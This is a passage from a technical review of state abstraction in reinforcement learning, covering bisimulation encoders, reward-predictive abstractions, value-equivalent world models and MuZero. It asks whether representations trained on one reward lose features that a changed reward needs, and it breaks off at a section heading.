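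Sampling can also lead the encoder to keep irrelevant features. Suppose door A is open and the policy waits on 90% of steps but presses A's switch on the other 10%, which shuts the door and earns nothing. Two states that differ only in door B then have the same average reward, 0.9, so the policy-dependent metric assigns no reward difference to them. But the DBC loss compares rewards from single sampled steps, which differ whenever the robot waits in one state and presses the switch in the other. This happens 18% of the time. The average target is therefore above zero for a pair that the theory treats as identical, which slightly pushes the encoder to separate them.

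Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for comparing individual rewards rather than averages. In their example, a policy picks evenly between two actions in each of two states. One action earns 1 and the other 0, but which action earns 1 differs between the states. The average rewards match, so the policy-dependent metric gives a distance of zero even though an agent should act differently in the two states. Their revised metric averages the absolute differences between rewards, which gives such states a positive distance. It also learns how much weight to put on rewards relative to next states, whereas earlier methods fix that weight in advance. These changes can preserve more of what the current task needs. However, in their comparison on nine simulated control tasks, they trained and scored each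 encoder on the same task, so the results don't show how the encoders would perform under a changed reward.

Luo and colleagues measured directly how well encoders filter out noise. For each observation they built 16 positive examples, which show the same task-relevant state with different noise, and drew 16 negative examples at random. If Pos and Neg are the average latent distances to the two kinds of example, their score is

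DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

An encoder that filters out all the noise scores 1, because noise never changes its latent state. To isolate the effect of the distance loss, they trained a separate encoder on that loss alone while a standard agent collected the data. This encoder filtered out some of the noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next latent state. Adding a reward-prediction loss to the next-state encoder improved its score only slightly.

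These tests used noise drawn afresh at every step. The maze experiment suggests that training an encoder to predict its own future encourages it to drop such noise, which is unpredictable, but does much less to remove variables that are predictable but irrelevant, like door B. A high filtering score is therefore weak evidence about whether the encoder has discarded features that a new reward might need. The same formula could test this if the positive examples differed in door B instead of in noise, but Luo and colleagues did not use it that way.

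### VIBES and the limits of a fixed-size latent state

The method of Freed and colleagues, which they call VIBES, avoids learned distances altogether. An encoder summarizes the history of observations and actions in a latent state z_t. Its training maximizes the expected sum over time of

log [ p̂(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) / p̂_adv(z_t | history) ] + log p̂(r_t | z_t, a_t)

The last term raises the score when the latent state predicts the current reward. In the ratio, p̂ is a dynamics model that predicts z_t from the previous latent state and action, and p̂_adv is an adversary that predicts it from the full history. If the encoder dropped information at time t − 1 that helps predict z_t, the adversary predicts better than the dynamics model and the score falls. Training then restores that information.

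For the door-A reward, the latent state must contain the position of door A. In the rewired room, where door A opens only while door B is shut, it must also contain the position of door B, because the dynamics model cannot predict what A's switch will do without it. In the original room, the objective neither favors nor penalizes encoding door B. VIBES relies on the limited capacity of its latent state to drop such details, whereas DBC's distance loss moves states together even when the latent state has spare capacity. The VIBES latent state is a unit vector with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each coordinate.

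Freed and colleagues compared agents on six simulated control tasks with background videos that the agents had not seen in training. VIBES had the highest average return, 701, which fell to 606 without the adversary. Its clearest lead was on the task where a two-jointed arm must reach a target, with a score of 930 against 598 for the best earlier method. This may be because the agent's actions do not move the target, so methods that concentrate on what the agent controls may represent it poorly. VIBES has to encode the target because the reward depends on it. On two robot-arm tasks with photographed rooms as backgrounds, VIBES performed about as well as a DreamerV3 agent with three times as many learned parameters. It also beat DreamerV3 at steering a simulated snake of 100 links from a list of 401 numbers, so its benefits are not limited to images.

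All of these experiments evaluate the agent on the reward it trained with. Freed and colleagues contrast their method with large world models such as DreamerV4, which learn from unlabeled video without a task and need much larger models and datasets. They say that a new reward requires relearning the representation, which follows from how the objective works, but they report no test of it. Relearning might not be necessary for an encoder with enough spare capacity, because the objective neither rewards nor penalizes encoding door B, so the encoder could keep that information.

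### When the reward is sparse or constant

A policy that never reaches a reward makes every policy-dependent distance zero, and rare rewards come close to doing the same. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove how closely the average distance tracks the rewards. Suppose each state leads to exactly one next state under the current policy, and pick two states at random from those that the policy visits in the long run. One step later, the agent's two new states are again a random pair of the same kind. If D is the average distance between such pairs and Δ is the average difference in their rewards, the policy-dependent metric gives

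D = Δ + γD, and therefore D = Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns 1 in half of the states it visits has Δ = 0.5 and D = 50. If it earns 1 in 1% of them, Δ is about 0.02 and D is about 2. If it earns the same reward everywhere, D is 0. The ordinary metric does not have this weakness because it takes the maximum over all actions, so it counts rewards that the policy never collects.

The encoder then loses features that even the original task will need, and this problem can reinforce itself. A policy given a nearly uniform latent state is unlikely to find the reward, and until it does, reward differences stay near zero.

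In practice, the opposite failure can also occur, with latent vectors growing without limit. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this when they trained DBC on a version of the pole-balancing task that gave a reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. The agent failed the task. This can happen because the loss sets its target with a learned dynamics model. If the model predicts next states that are farther apart than the current ones, the encoder moves its latent states farther apart, the model's predictions spread in turn, and the distances keep growing. Soft actor-critic without any distance loss solved the same task, though it failed when the task included many noisy inputs.

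They proposed three remedies:

- They bound the length of the latent vectors, using the fact that no exact bisimulation distance can exceed the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ. This prevents the runaway growth.
- They add an internal reward for reaching states that the dynamics model predicted badly. The agent explores more, and the reward differences are no longer all zero.
- They train the latent states of consecutive steps to reveal which action the agent took between them.

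On a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, only agents with both the bound and the internal reward succeeded. The action-prediction loss made their learning faster and steadier.

Of the three, action prediction is the most relevant to a change of reward. The encoder has to represent door B, whatever the reward is, because otherwise two consecutive latent states would not show that the robot pressed B's switch. The internal reward's effect is less predictable. It can separate states that the task reward does not distinguish, but only where the dynamics model makes errors, and the effect fades as the model improves. Liang and colleagues also replace the observed reward difference, using one computed from a randomized predictor that they train on the sum of several future rewards. Both groups introduced their changes to help agents learn the original task, and they measured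 that in their experiments.

A reward can also matter little because it is easy to predict. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), a study of world models that plan from images, tracked the error of a reward predictor during training on a navigation task. The error soon fell close to zero and stayed there, and the reward had negligible influence on the latent states. The main experiments therefore drop the reward and compare states only by how they change. The resulting encoder is not tied to one task's reward, but merging every state would now satisfy the bisimulation equations, so other parts of the training must keep states apart.

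### Few tests need a discarded feature

Most experiments on these encoders change something other than the reward. In Luo and colleagues' generalization test, the noise changes while the reward and the task-relevant dynamics stay the same. Freed and colleagues change the background videos. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) changes the layout of a maze. Its method learns reusable movement skills from recorded data and compares states by the actions that lead toward a goal, replacing DBC's |r_i − r_j| with |a_i − a_j|. The skills transferred to new mazes better than those of earlier methods.

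Abbasfar and colleagues motivate their method with a kitchen robot that should move a kettle the same way whether the microwave door is open or shut. Ignoring the door is right for that task, but a reward-specific encoder faces a harder case when someone later asks the robot to shut the door. Changing a maze's layout doesn't test that case.

None of these studies trains a bisimulation encoder on one reward, freezes it, and then trains a policy on a reward that depends on something the old reward made irrelevant. The walking experiment uses a frozen encoder but doesn't involve a discarded feature. The maze experiment includes a feature that the encoder represents weakly, but it doesn't train a new policy. The evidence for failure after a change of reward therefore comes from proofs, small examples and the measured drop in sensitivity to y. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing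 apparently irrelevant information could lead to unsafe decisions in situations new to the agent, but they did not test this.

The maze experiment by Bastankhah and colleagues could be extended to test a new reward. A researcher could train DBC on the x-only reward, freeze the encoder, and train a new policy on it to reach (10, 10). Comparing that policy's return with the return of a policy that uses an encoder trained on the goal reward would help to show whether the x-only encoder had lost y or still encoded it weakly.

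## Abstractions that keep only values or best actions

A bisimulation keeps enough information to predict the rewards that follow from any course of action. An agent that only has to do its original task well needs to know only the value of each action, or only which action is best. An abstraction that keeps only this information can merge more states without losing any reward on the original task, but it works for fewer new rewards.

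### Five levels of abstraction

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted state abstractions into five levels, according to what the states in a block must have in common. Walsh and colleagues, the same three researchers, summarize the levels and the guarantees at each. Write Q^π(s, a) for the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, and Q*(s, a) for the same quantity when it then follows the best policy. The table covers two ways of finding a policy. One is planning on the block averages. The other is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and after every step moves it toward

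r + γ max over a′ of Q(φ(s′), a′)

| Level | What the states in a block share | Does planning on the blocks find a best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (bisimulation) | Rewards and chances of reaching each block, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| All values | Q^π for every action and every policy that reads only the blocks | Yes | Yes |
| Best values | Q* for every action | Yes | Yes |
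| Best action and its value | One best action, worth the same in each state | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| Best action | One best action | Not always | Not always |

Each level allows every merger that the level above it allows, and more. Preserving all values instead of the model loses the timing of rewards. Suppose every action in state s gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and nothing afterwards, while every action in state t gives nothing immediately and a reward of 1 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, both states are worth 0.9 under every policy. An abstraction that preserves only values can therefore merge them, but a bisimulation can't because their immediate rewards differ.

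An abstraction that keeps only the best values discards the consequences of later mistakes. Suppose a robot starts in one of two corridors, each leading to its own room. Both rooms have a lever and a button, and using either one ends the run. The lever gives a reward of 1 in both rooms, while the button gives −5 in the left room and 0 in the right room. In a corridor, the robot can go forward or cross to the other corridor. The best policy always pulls the lever, so with a discount factor of 0.9, going forward is worth 0.9 and crossing is worth 0.81 from either corridor. The corridors can therefore share a block. A policy that goes forward and presses the button gives them different values, so an abstraction that preserves the values of all policies keeps them separate.

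The grid world of Walsh and colleagues shows what the last two steps discard. Each state has a position, a color and a counter, and the agent can raise the color or the counter at a cost. Raising the counter always costs 1, so no level needs to record it. Raising the color costs more the higher the color already is, so the best-values abstraction keeps the color because it affects the value of that action. But raising the color is never the best action, so the next level drops the color and keeps only the position. The best-action level also drops the vertical coordinate, and planning with only the horizontal one gives a worse policy.

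Planning can fail at the best-action level even when the blocks can represent the best policy. Suppose taking the left path gives a reward of −1 and leads to a chest with a reward of 10, while taking the right path gives no reward and leads to a chest with a reward of 1. The best action at either chest is to open it, so the two chests can share a block, with an average reward of 5.5. With γ = 0.9, a planner that uses this block computes a value of −1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 3.95 for the left path and 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 for the right. It sends the agent right, for a discounted return of 0.9 instead of 8. The level above keeps the chests in separate blocks because opening them has different values.

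The guarantees in the table all concern the original reward. A bisimulation also works for any new reward that is constant on its blocks, provided the dynamics stay the same, but the coarser levels don't guarantee this. In the corridor example, suppose the lever now gives a reward only in the left room and the button does nothing. This reward is constant on every block, since neither corridor gives a reward and each room has its own block. A robot that can tell the corridors apart earns 0.9 from the left one by going straight ahead and 0.81 from the right one by crossing over, for an average of 0.855 if it is equally likely to start in either. A robot that can't tell them apart earns at most 0.45 on average, by always going forward. It does worse because the abstraction merges corridors that lead to different blocks, which a bisimulation would not allow.

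### Column world

Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compare the two ends of this range. They call an abstraction reward-maximizing if it keeps enough to earn the most reward in the original task. They call it reward-predictive if the block is as good as the full state for predicting rewards:

E[ (r₁, …, r_t) | s, a₁, …, a_t ] = E[ (r₁, …, r_t) | φ(s), a₁, …, a_t ]

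for every starting state s and every sequence of actions. In a deterministic world, the coarsest abstraction with this property is also the coarsest bisimulation. With random transitions the equation is somewhat looser, because it compares only expected rewards for actions fixed in advance.

Their example, column world, is a grid of three rows and three columns. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and earns a reward of 1 when it enters the right column from the center. The row never affects the reward, so a reward-predictive abstraction can merge each column into one state. For example, moving right, down and right from any cell in the left column gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the three-state version predicts the same rewards.

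A reward-maximizing abstraction can merge all nine cells into one block. If the cells are weighted equally, moving right has an average reward of one third and the other actions have none, so the planner always moves right. That is the best policy if the run ends once the agent enters the right column. But the single block isn't enough to predict rewards, because it doesn't show whether the agent is one or two steps from the right column.

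*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) uses a three-state example to show how merging states can lose information about when reward arrives. A single action moves the agent from the first state to the second, then to the third, and only staying in the third gives reward. If the first two states share a block, that block sometimes leads back to itself and sometimes to the third state, so a certain reward at a known time becomes a chance of reward at an uncertain time. The paper also distinguishes value-predictive abstractions, which keep enough to predict the value of one particular policy and therefore depend on that policy, from reward-predictive abstractions, which don't depend on a policy.

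Two new rewards, which are not in either paper, test how useful each abstraction remains when the objective changes. The first gives 1 for every step that ends in the center column, and the second gives 1 for every step that ends in the middle row. To make the comparison fair, the original reward is also given on every step that ends in the right column, and runs never end. The agent starts in a random cell and stays where it is if it tries to leave the grid, and γ is 0.9. The table gives the best average return of a memoryless policy that chooses one fixed action for each internal state.

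| Reward for each step that ends in | All nine cells | Three columns | Left column, other two merged | One state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right column (original) | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Center column | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Middle row | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The two-block abstraction is the coarsest that preserves the best action and its value. Moving right is worth 10 from the center and right columns, and 9 from the left column. All four abstractions are equally good for the original reward, so a designer couldn't distinguish them by measuring only the agent's performance on the original task.

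When the reward is for being in the center column, an agent that knows its column can move there in one step and then stay by pushing against the top wall. An agent with a single state has to take the same action everywhere. Its best choice is to keep moving up, which earns 10 if it starts in the center column and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.3. The column abstraction fails in the same way when the reward is for being in the middle row. An agent that can't see its row does best by only moving sideways, which earns 10 in only one of the three rows.

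Memory would help here, because the walls let an agent work out its row without seeing it. An agent that moved up twice and then down once would be in the middle row whatever its starting point, and if it then moved sideways forever it would earn about 8.4. The learning agents in the experiments below choose actions from the current state alone, so they can't do this.

Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that an abstraction by columns would be no use for later tasks arranged in rows.

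### Transfer between tasks with the same structure

Lehnert and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether reward-predictive abstractions transfer better. The first tried every abstraction, so that the results would not depend on a particular learning algorithm. Nine states can be divided into blocks in 21,147 ways, counting the division that merges nothing. The researchers scored each abstraction on one randomly chosen task by the reward that the resulting policy earned and, separately, by the error of the abstraction's reward predictions along ten-step random walks. They then took the best 5% on each score and measured how much reward those abstractions earned on the other tasks.

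They used three sets of tasks:

- Column worlds in which the rewarded column and the position of a barrier change.
- 100 random tasks, built by generating random three-state tasks and expanding all of them to nine states with one shared abstraction.
- Grid worlds with two possible goal locations and four wall layouts, which no abstraction can compress without some loss.

In all three sets, the abstractions selected for accurate reward prediction earned more on average than those selected for high reward. But in the column worlds the two groups covered the same range of returns, so some abstractions selected for high reward also transferred well. An abstraction that merges nothing scores perfectly on both measures and always transfers. When the researchers allowed only abstractions with exactly three blocks, the advantage of selecting for reward prediction shrank in the grid worlds, because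 an agent must know its position to navigate, and three blocks can't distinguish nine positions.

Their next experiment gave the agent tasks with different structures, so that it had to choose among several abstractions. Each sequence contained 20 nine-state tasks. Every task came from a three-state cycle, with the action labels and the rewarded transition shuffled, and one of two hidden abstractions expanded it to nine states. One of the two appeared in 75% of the tasks. The agent kept a library of abstractions and, when a new task arrived, gave each one a weight of

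n(φ) × exp(−β ℓ(φ))

Here n(φ) is the number of earlier tasks that used φ, ℓ(φ) is its loss on the new task, and β sets how much the fit to the new task counts. An abstraction not yet in the library gets a fixed number α in place of n(φ). The loss measures either errors in predicted reward or how much reward the policy loses.

With a large enough β, both versions of the agent earned the maximum reward, but the reward-predictive agent needed fewer abstractions. It stored two and correctly used the more common one for 75% of the tasks. The reward-maximizing agent needed at least four or five, and for large α it stored a new abstraction for almost every task. Across 100 sequences, it mostly memorized solutions instead of reusing them. These results are evidence about reuse, but they don't show how badly a fixed abstraction fails, because the agent saw the complete table of transitions and rewards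 for each task and could add an abstraction whenever it needed one.

In the third experiment, the agent had to learn each task from its own experience. The tasks used two 10-by-10 mazes that were mirror images of each other, so the best action differed in every cell. The researchers added an irrelevant variable to each maze, making either every cell randomly light or dark, or the cells in the right half randomly red, green or blue. Both versions had 200 states. The agent received only a state number from 0 to 199, so it had to discover which states were equivalent. It spent 200 episodes on each of five tasks and built a new abstraction from the data after each task.

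The reward-predictive agent learned to ignore light and dark in the first task and color in the second. It then reused these abstractions in the remaining three tasks, including in the opposite maze, and reached the goal in fewer steps on average. The reward-maximizing agent merged states with approximately equal action values and reused an abstraction only in the third task, which was identical to the first. Action values depend on the distance to the goal, so the groups of states it merged probably suited only one maze.

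Throughout this experiment, the agent also ran a copy of Q-learning on the uncompressed states. When no stored abstraction fitted, it could learn the task from the full state and then build a new abstraction, which an agent with only its compressed state can't do. Lehnert and colleagues consider the full-state copy essential for learning a new task efficiently, because an agent without it would probably build a poor abstraction.

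The last experiment compared reward-predictive abstractions with successor features, which predict how often an agent will encounter each feature of the state under a given policy:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … | s₁ = s, a₁ = a, π ]

If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, applying the same weights to the successor features ψ^π gives the value of the policy π. An agent can therefore evaluate an old policy under a new reward without relearning ψ^π. But ψ^π depends on the dynamics and the policy, so an agent that must behave differently has to relearn it.

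Two agents had to play scales on a simulated guitar, one using a reward-predictive abstraction and the other using successor features. The same note can be played at several places on the fretboard, and a reward-predictive abstraction can merge those places. Each agent chose among 12 notes, with a reward of 0 for a correct note and −1 for a wrong one. The agents learned the first scale, C-D-E-F-G-A-B, at about the same speed, and then had to learn A-B-C-D-E-F-G. In a sample run, the reward-predictive agent could play the second scale after ten episodes, while the agent that reused its successor features had not yet learned it. Both scales contain the sequence C-D-E-F-G, but this overlap didn't help the agent that reused successor features.

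The musical result depends on the new task treating equivalent fretboard positions alike. A reward for keeping the hand still, for example, would depend on which position produced the note, but the abstraction has merged those positions.

The experiments support the paper's claim that reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks, for tasks that share the same state equivalences. An abstraction learned on one task carries over without loss if its blocks are also a bisimulation of the new task, even if the block-level rewards and dynamics change completely. Lehnert and Littman state this condition explicitly, and most of the experiments meet it by design because the designers started from a small task and expanded it, though the grid worlds had no hidden abstraction.

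The claim fails for arbitrary new rewards. If the column-world reward for each cell and action were drawn independently from a continuous range, the chance that the rewards matched within columns would be zero. The best policy might still be the same in every row, but only by luck. The experiments also use small tasks with a separate table entry for each state, and Lehnert and colleagues leave the case where an abstraction has discarded too much to later work.

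### A neural network that discarded a digit it later needed

*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) extended the method to images. The algorithm starts with all observations in one cluster and splits it wherever a neural network predicts different immediate rewards. It then computes successor features that count visits to the current clusters, and splits any cluster whose members' successor features differ. It repeats this until the clusters stop changing. A second network learns to assign each image to its cluster. The procedure resembles the block splitting used to find a bisimulation, but it works from recorded experience and needs no table of transition probabilities.

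The algorithm provably finds a reward-predictive abstraction with as few clusters as possible if its predictions are accurate enough and γ is below one half. With γ that low, a reward two steps away counts for less than a quarter as much as an immediate one. In practice, the algorithm also worked with much higher values of γ.

The test task was a combination lock with three dials, shown to the agent as images of handwritten digits. The agent received a reward when the left and center dials both showed nine. The right dial spun at random, and its digit didn't matter. The algorithm found exactly 100 clusters, one for each combination of the left and center digits, after setting aside less than 0.5% of the data as errors.

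They then froze the trained network and trained only one new layer on top of it in three new tasks:

- One action swaps the left and center digits, and the rewarded combination is 5 and 6.
- The center dial turns in the opposite direction, and the rewarded combination is 7 and 4.
- The left dial is broken instead of the right one, and the lock pays when the center and right dials both show nine.

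The experiment compared this agent with two versions of DQN, a deep-learning form of Q-learning, over 20 random seeds. One version started from random weights and the other from the weights it had learned on the original lock. The agent with the frozen network earned more reward per step than both in all three tasks. The DQN agent that started from its old weights did worse than the one that started from random weights, because it first had to unlearn its old behavior.

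The first two tasks keep the old equivalences, since the right digit is still irrelevant. The third breaks them because its reward depends on a digit the network has discarded. That makes it the kind of frozen-encoder test missing from the studies of bisimulation encoders. Yet the agent's advantage was even larger on this task than on the other two.

The agent succeeded without seeing the right dial's digit. It turned the center dial to nine, which the network could still represent, and then kept turning the right dial until the reward arrived. Its value estimates also started near zero, so once turning the right dial had a positive value, the agent repeated that action instead of exploring. Its new policy was good even though its abstraction could no longer predict the reward. Repeating one action would not work if the agent had to pull a handle when the right dial showed nine, with a penalty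 for pulling it too early, because it would need to know the digit. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks could force the agent to start again.

This result means that a good score on a new reward with a frozen encoder doesn't show that the encoder kept every feature in that reward, since the policy may not need all of them. A missing feature matters only if the best action depends on it. In the lock, the best action is to turn the right dial, whatever digit it shows, until the lock opens.

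### One abstraction for a set of rewards

A designer who knows roughly which rewards to expect can build one abstraction that serves all of them. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) describes efficient ways to compute abstractions that preserve near-optimal behavior across a distribution of tasks, and shows that these abstractions reduced the experience needed to learn in simple environments. The paper also identifies cases where a state abstraction makes learning worse. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* tests one such case, built from three chains of states, in 50 runs.

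An earlier workshop paper, *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning* by Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, gives more detail. The dynamics stay fixed, and each new task draws its reward from the same unknown distribution. The designer solves m tasks and merges two states if merging them was acceptable in nearly all of these. For a tolerance δ, the required number of tasks is

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / δ²

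With δ = 0.1, this is about 600 solved tasks, after which merging a given pair of states is acceptable for the next task with probability at least 0.81. The guarantee covers only rewards from the same distribution, and a reward that comes up in one task out of a thousand could still depend on a distinction that the abstraction drops.

To decide which states to merge, Abel and colleagues divide the range of possible values into intervals of width d. Two states can share a block if, for every action, their best values fall into the same interval. This is an approximate form of the best-values level. For a single task, the loss is at most

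2d R_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the highest reward per step. The bound can be very loose. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and the width of 0.05 that they used in their experiments, it is 10, which is also the highest value any policy could reach.

The abstraction sped up learning in a grid 10 cells high and 30 wide, where the goal could appear anywhere in the top row. But it gave no improvement over ordinary Q-learning in a grid of four connected rooms, where the goal could appear in the corners of three of them. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the agent spending most steps inside the same block, where its actions seem to change nothing and any reward is credited to many states at once. When they added longer actions that carry the agent from one block to another, the agent learned faster than with either the abstraction or the longer actions alone.

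*Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (Asadi, Abel and Littman, 2020) reports a more favorable result. Its algorithm learns to divide a continuous state space into discrete blocks, with a bound on the value lost. Simple Q-learning on these blocks then learns new control problems effectively.

The agent in the four rooms fails because its blocks don't help it explore, not because they lack a feature. Even blocks that lose little reward can leave an agent slow to find the goal in this way. A designer whose agent struggles after the reward changes should therefore check both whether its blocks can still represent a good policy and whether the agent can find that policy with the experience it has.

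## World models trained only to predict value

A world model can also keep only the information needed to predict value. A planner that looks several steps ahead uses each predicted state mainly to estimate how much reward will follow from it. Predicting the wrong state therefore doesn't hurt the plan if that state has the same value as the right one. Some of the strongest planning agents learn their models this way, so they don't have to predict every detail of the next image. But a new reward changes the values of states, and errors that were harmless under the old reward can then lead to worse plans.

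### Value equivalence

Planners often work by repeating an operation called the Bellman update. It takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, and computes

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The Bellman update for a policy π sets the value of each state s to the return the agent can expect if it follows π for one step and then receives v(s′) for the state s′ it reaches. Repeating the update from any starting function converges to the value of π.

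Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that such a planner uses its model only to compute these updates. Let T̃_π be the update computed with the model's rewards and transitions instead of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

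T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

A model that meets this condition can be wrong about everything else.

The condition extends beyond the policies in Π and the functions in 𝒱. If the model predicts rewards correctly, it also gives correct updates for any weighted sum of functions in 𝒱. Every policy is a state-by-state mixture of actions, so if Π contains, for each action, a policy that always takes it, the condition holds for all policies. Three such policies are enough in the room with two doors. The model is therefore limited by the functions in 𝒱.

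Suppose 𝒱 contains every function that depends only on door A. A model that predicts door A correctly, but predicts that door B is equally likely to be open or shut after any action, is value equivalent for all policies and all functions in 𝒱. Now suppose the reward changes to depend on door B, and the model is given the correct new reward. The policy that always waits has a value of 10 if door B is open and 0 if it is shut. This value function depends on door B, so it is outside 𝒱, and the model updates it incorrectly. The update gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 instead of 10 when door B is open, and 4.5 instead of 0 when it is shut.

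A model can stay correct for a policy after the reward changes. Reversing the sign of every reward, for example, multiplies each policy's value function by −1, so a model that was value equivalent for the old function is still correct for that policy. But the best policy will usually be different after the reversal, and 𝒱 may not include its value function.

### Three successor states

A world model trained only to predict value can lead to bad decisions when the reward changes. Suppose an action always leads to the second of three states, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A model that predicts the first and third states with probability one half each gives an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. If a new reward changes the values to 0, 1 and 0, the action is still worth 1, but the model predicts 0. A planner using this model would choose another action worth 0.5 if one were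 available, and lose half of the available value. If the new values were 1, 0 and 1, the model would predict 1 for an action worth 0.

Many other models fit the old values equally well. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the predicted probabilities. They must satisfy

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

p₂ + 2p₃ = 1

The solutions are (t, 1 − 2t, t) for any t between 0 and 0.5. The true transition has t = 0 and the wrong model has t = 0.5. Under the new values of 0, 1 and 0, the predicted value falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 0.5. Training on both sets of values would fix t at 0.

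A transition row for n possible next states has n − 1 free probabilities, because the row must add up to one. Each value function supplies one equation, so fixing the row generally takes n − 1 value functions whose equations are independent of one another and of the sum requirement. (Grimm and colleagues' bound reaches zero at n functions because it doesn't use that requirement.) Fewer can be enough in special cases. For example, if the action led to the third state, worth 2, only one model would give an expected value of 2.

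The room has 48 states, so determining the probabilities in each row takes 47 functions that give independent equations. The functions that depend only on door A give one such equation, which leaves 46 probabilities free in each row.

A model with limited capacity can't represent everything, so Grimm and colleagues let it ignore details that don't affect the value updates it is trained to get right. In a grid of four rooms, a game of catch and a pole-balancing task, they collected data with random actions and trained models of restricted size. Some models learned to predict next states accurately, and others learned to give correct updates for a chosen set of functions. Policies planned with the models trained on updates earned more reward, especially when the size limits were tight. Each model was used to plan for the same task that supplied its training rewards, so the experiments don't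 measure how much performance would suffer if the task changed.

### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero, an agent that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, consists of three networks that learn together:

- The representation network turns past observations, such as recent screens of a video game, into a latent state.
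- The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and outputs a reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy.

MuZero chooses each action with a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many action sequences in the model and focuses on the promising ones. It simulates 800 sequences per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

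For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the recorded actions through the dynamics network for K = 5 steps. The loss is

Σ_k [ ℓ_r(reward) + ℓ_v(value) + ℓ_p(policy) ] + c‖θ‖², summed over k = 0, …, K

where each ℓ measures the error of one prediction and the last term keeps the network weights θ small. The target for the reward is the reward that the agent received. In Atari, the target for the value is the sum of the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows. In board games, it is the final result. The target for the policy is the share of its simulations that the search gave to each action.

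MuZero's training loss has no term that compares the model's prediction with the next observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the latent state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, and need not match the true state of the environment. On the tasks it was trained for, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier agent that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

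A MuZero robot trained on door A would need the position of door A to predict rewards and choose actions. The position of door B affects none of the three training targets (reward, value and policy), so the loss neither favors nor penalizes encoding it. The same is true of the VIBES objective.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that minimizing a MuZero-style loss also minimizes a value-equivalence loss for the policy that collected the data. A planner needs correct values for other policies too, because it improves on the current policy by comparing it with alternatives.

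### Testing MuZero's model on other policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far the model's accuracy extends. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task), 30 on a version of the game Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The runs lasted 100,000, 1 million and 500,000 training steps. For a given state and action sequence, they compared the discounted rewards that the environment pays with those that the model predicts:

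error = | Σ_k γ^k r_k − Σ_k γ^k r̂_k |

This measure leaves out the value network, so the errors come from the representation and dynamics networks alone.

Jinke He and colleagues first tested MuZero's models on the policy that had collected the training data, where the models should do best. The error in predicted value was close to zero over a few steps, but it grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. They conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for that policy.

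They then tried every action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and four steps in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This pattern appeared in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's policy became less random.

An agent might never need most of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested policies that the same agent had followed at other stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

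Errors in the learned model limited planning. Jinke He and colleagues replaced the value network in the search with random play inside the model, then ran the search with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, the search had some success in Cart Pole but did much worse than a search that used the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, the search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than it did with the true dynamics. In Breakout it didn't outperform the policy network.

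The policy network helps because it affects which actions the search tries. At each point in the search tree, MuZero picks the action with the highest

Q(z, a) + c · p(a | z) · √N / (1 + N_a)

The search chooses each action based on its average result so far, how often it has been tried, and the probability the policy network gives it, so it rarely tries actions with a low probability. He and colleagues tested this effect in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Searches guided by the policy network stayed closer to its choices than unguided searches did, and the model's predictions were more accurate along the action sequences they tried. The policy network therefore hides the model's errors by steering the search away from them.

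### Why a new reward exposes the errors

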